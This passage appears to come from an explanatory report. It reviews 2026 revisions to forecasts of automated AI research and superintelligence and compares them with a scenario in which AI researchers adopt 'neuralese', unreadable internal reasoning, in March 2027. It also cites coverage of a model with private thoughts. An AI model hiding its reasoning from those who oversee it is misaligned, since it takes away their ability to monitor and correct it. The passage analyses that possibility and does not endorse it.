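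Forecast timelines then shortened. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's findings put AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Later that month, Patel reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

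These updates concern how fast AI research will become automated, not whether automated researchers will choose neuralese. The closest real event so far is the news about Astra, which Chivers (2026) covered in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. Modest looping is far from the unlimited hidden reasoning that the scenario describes for March 2027.
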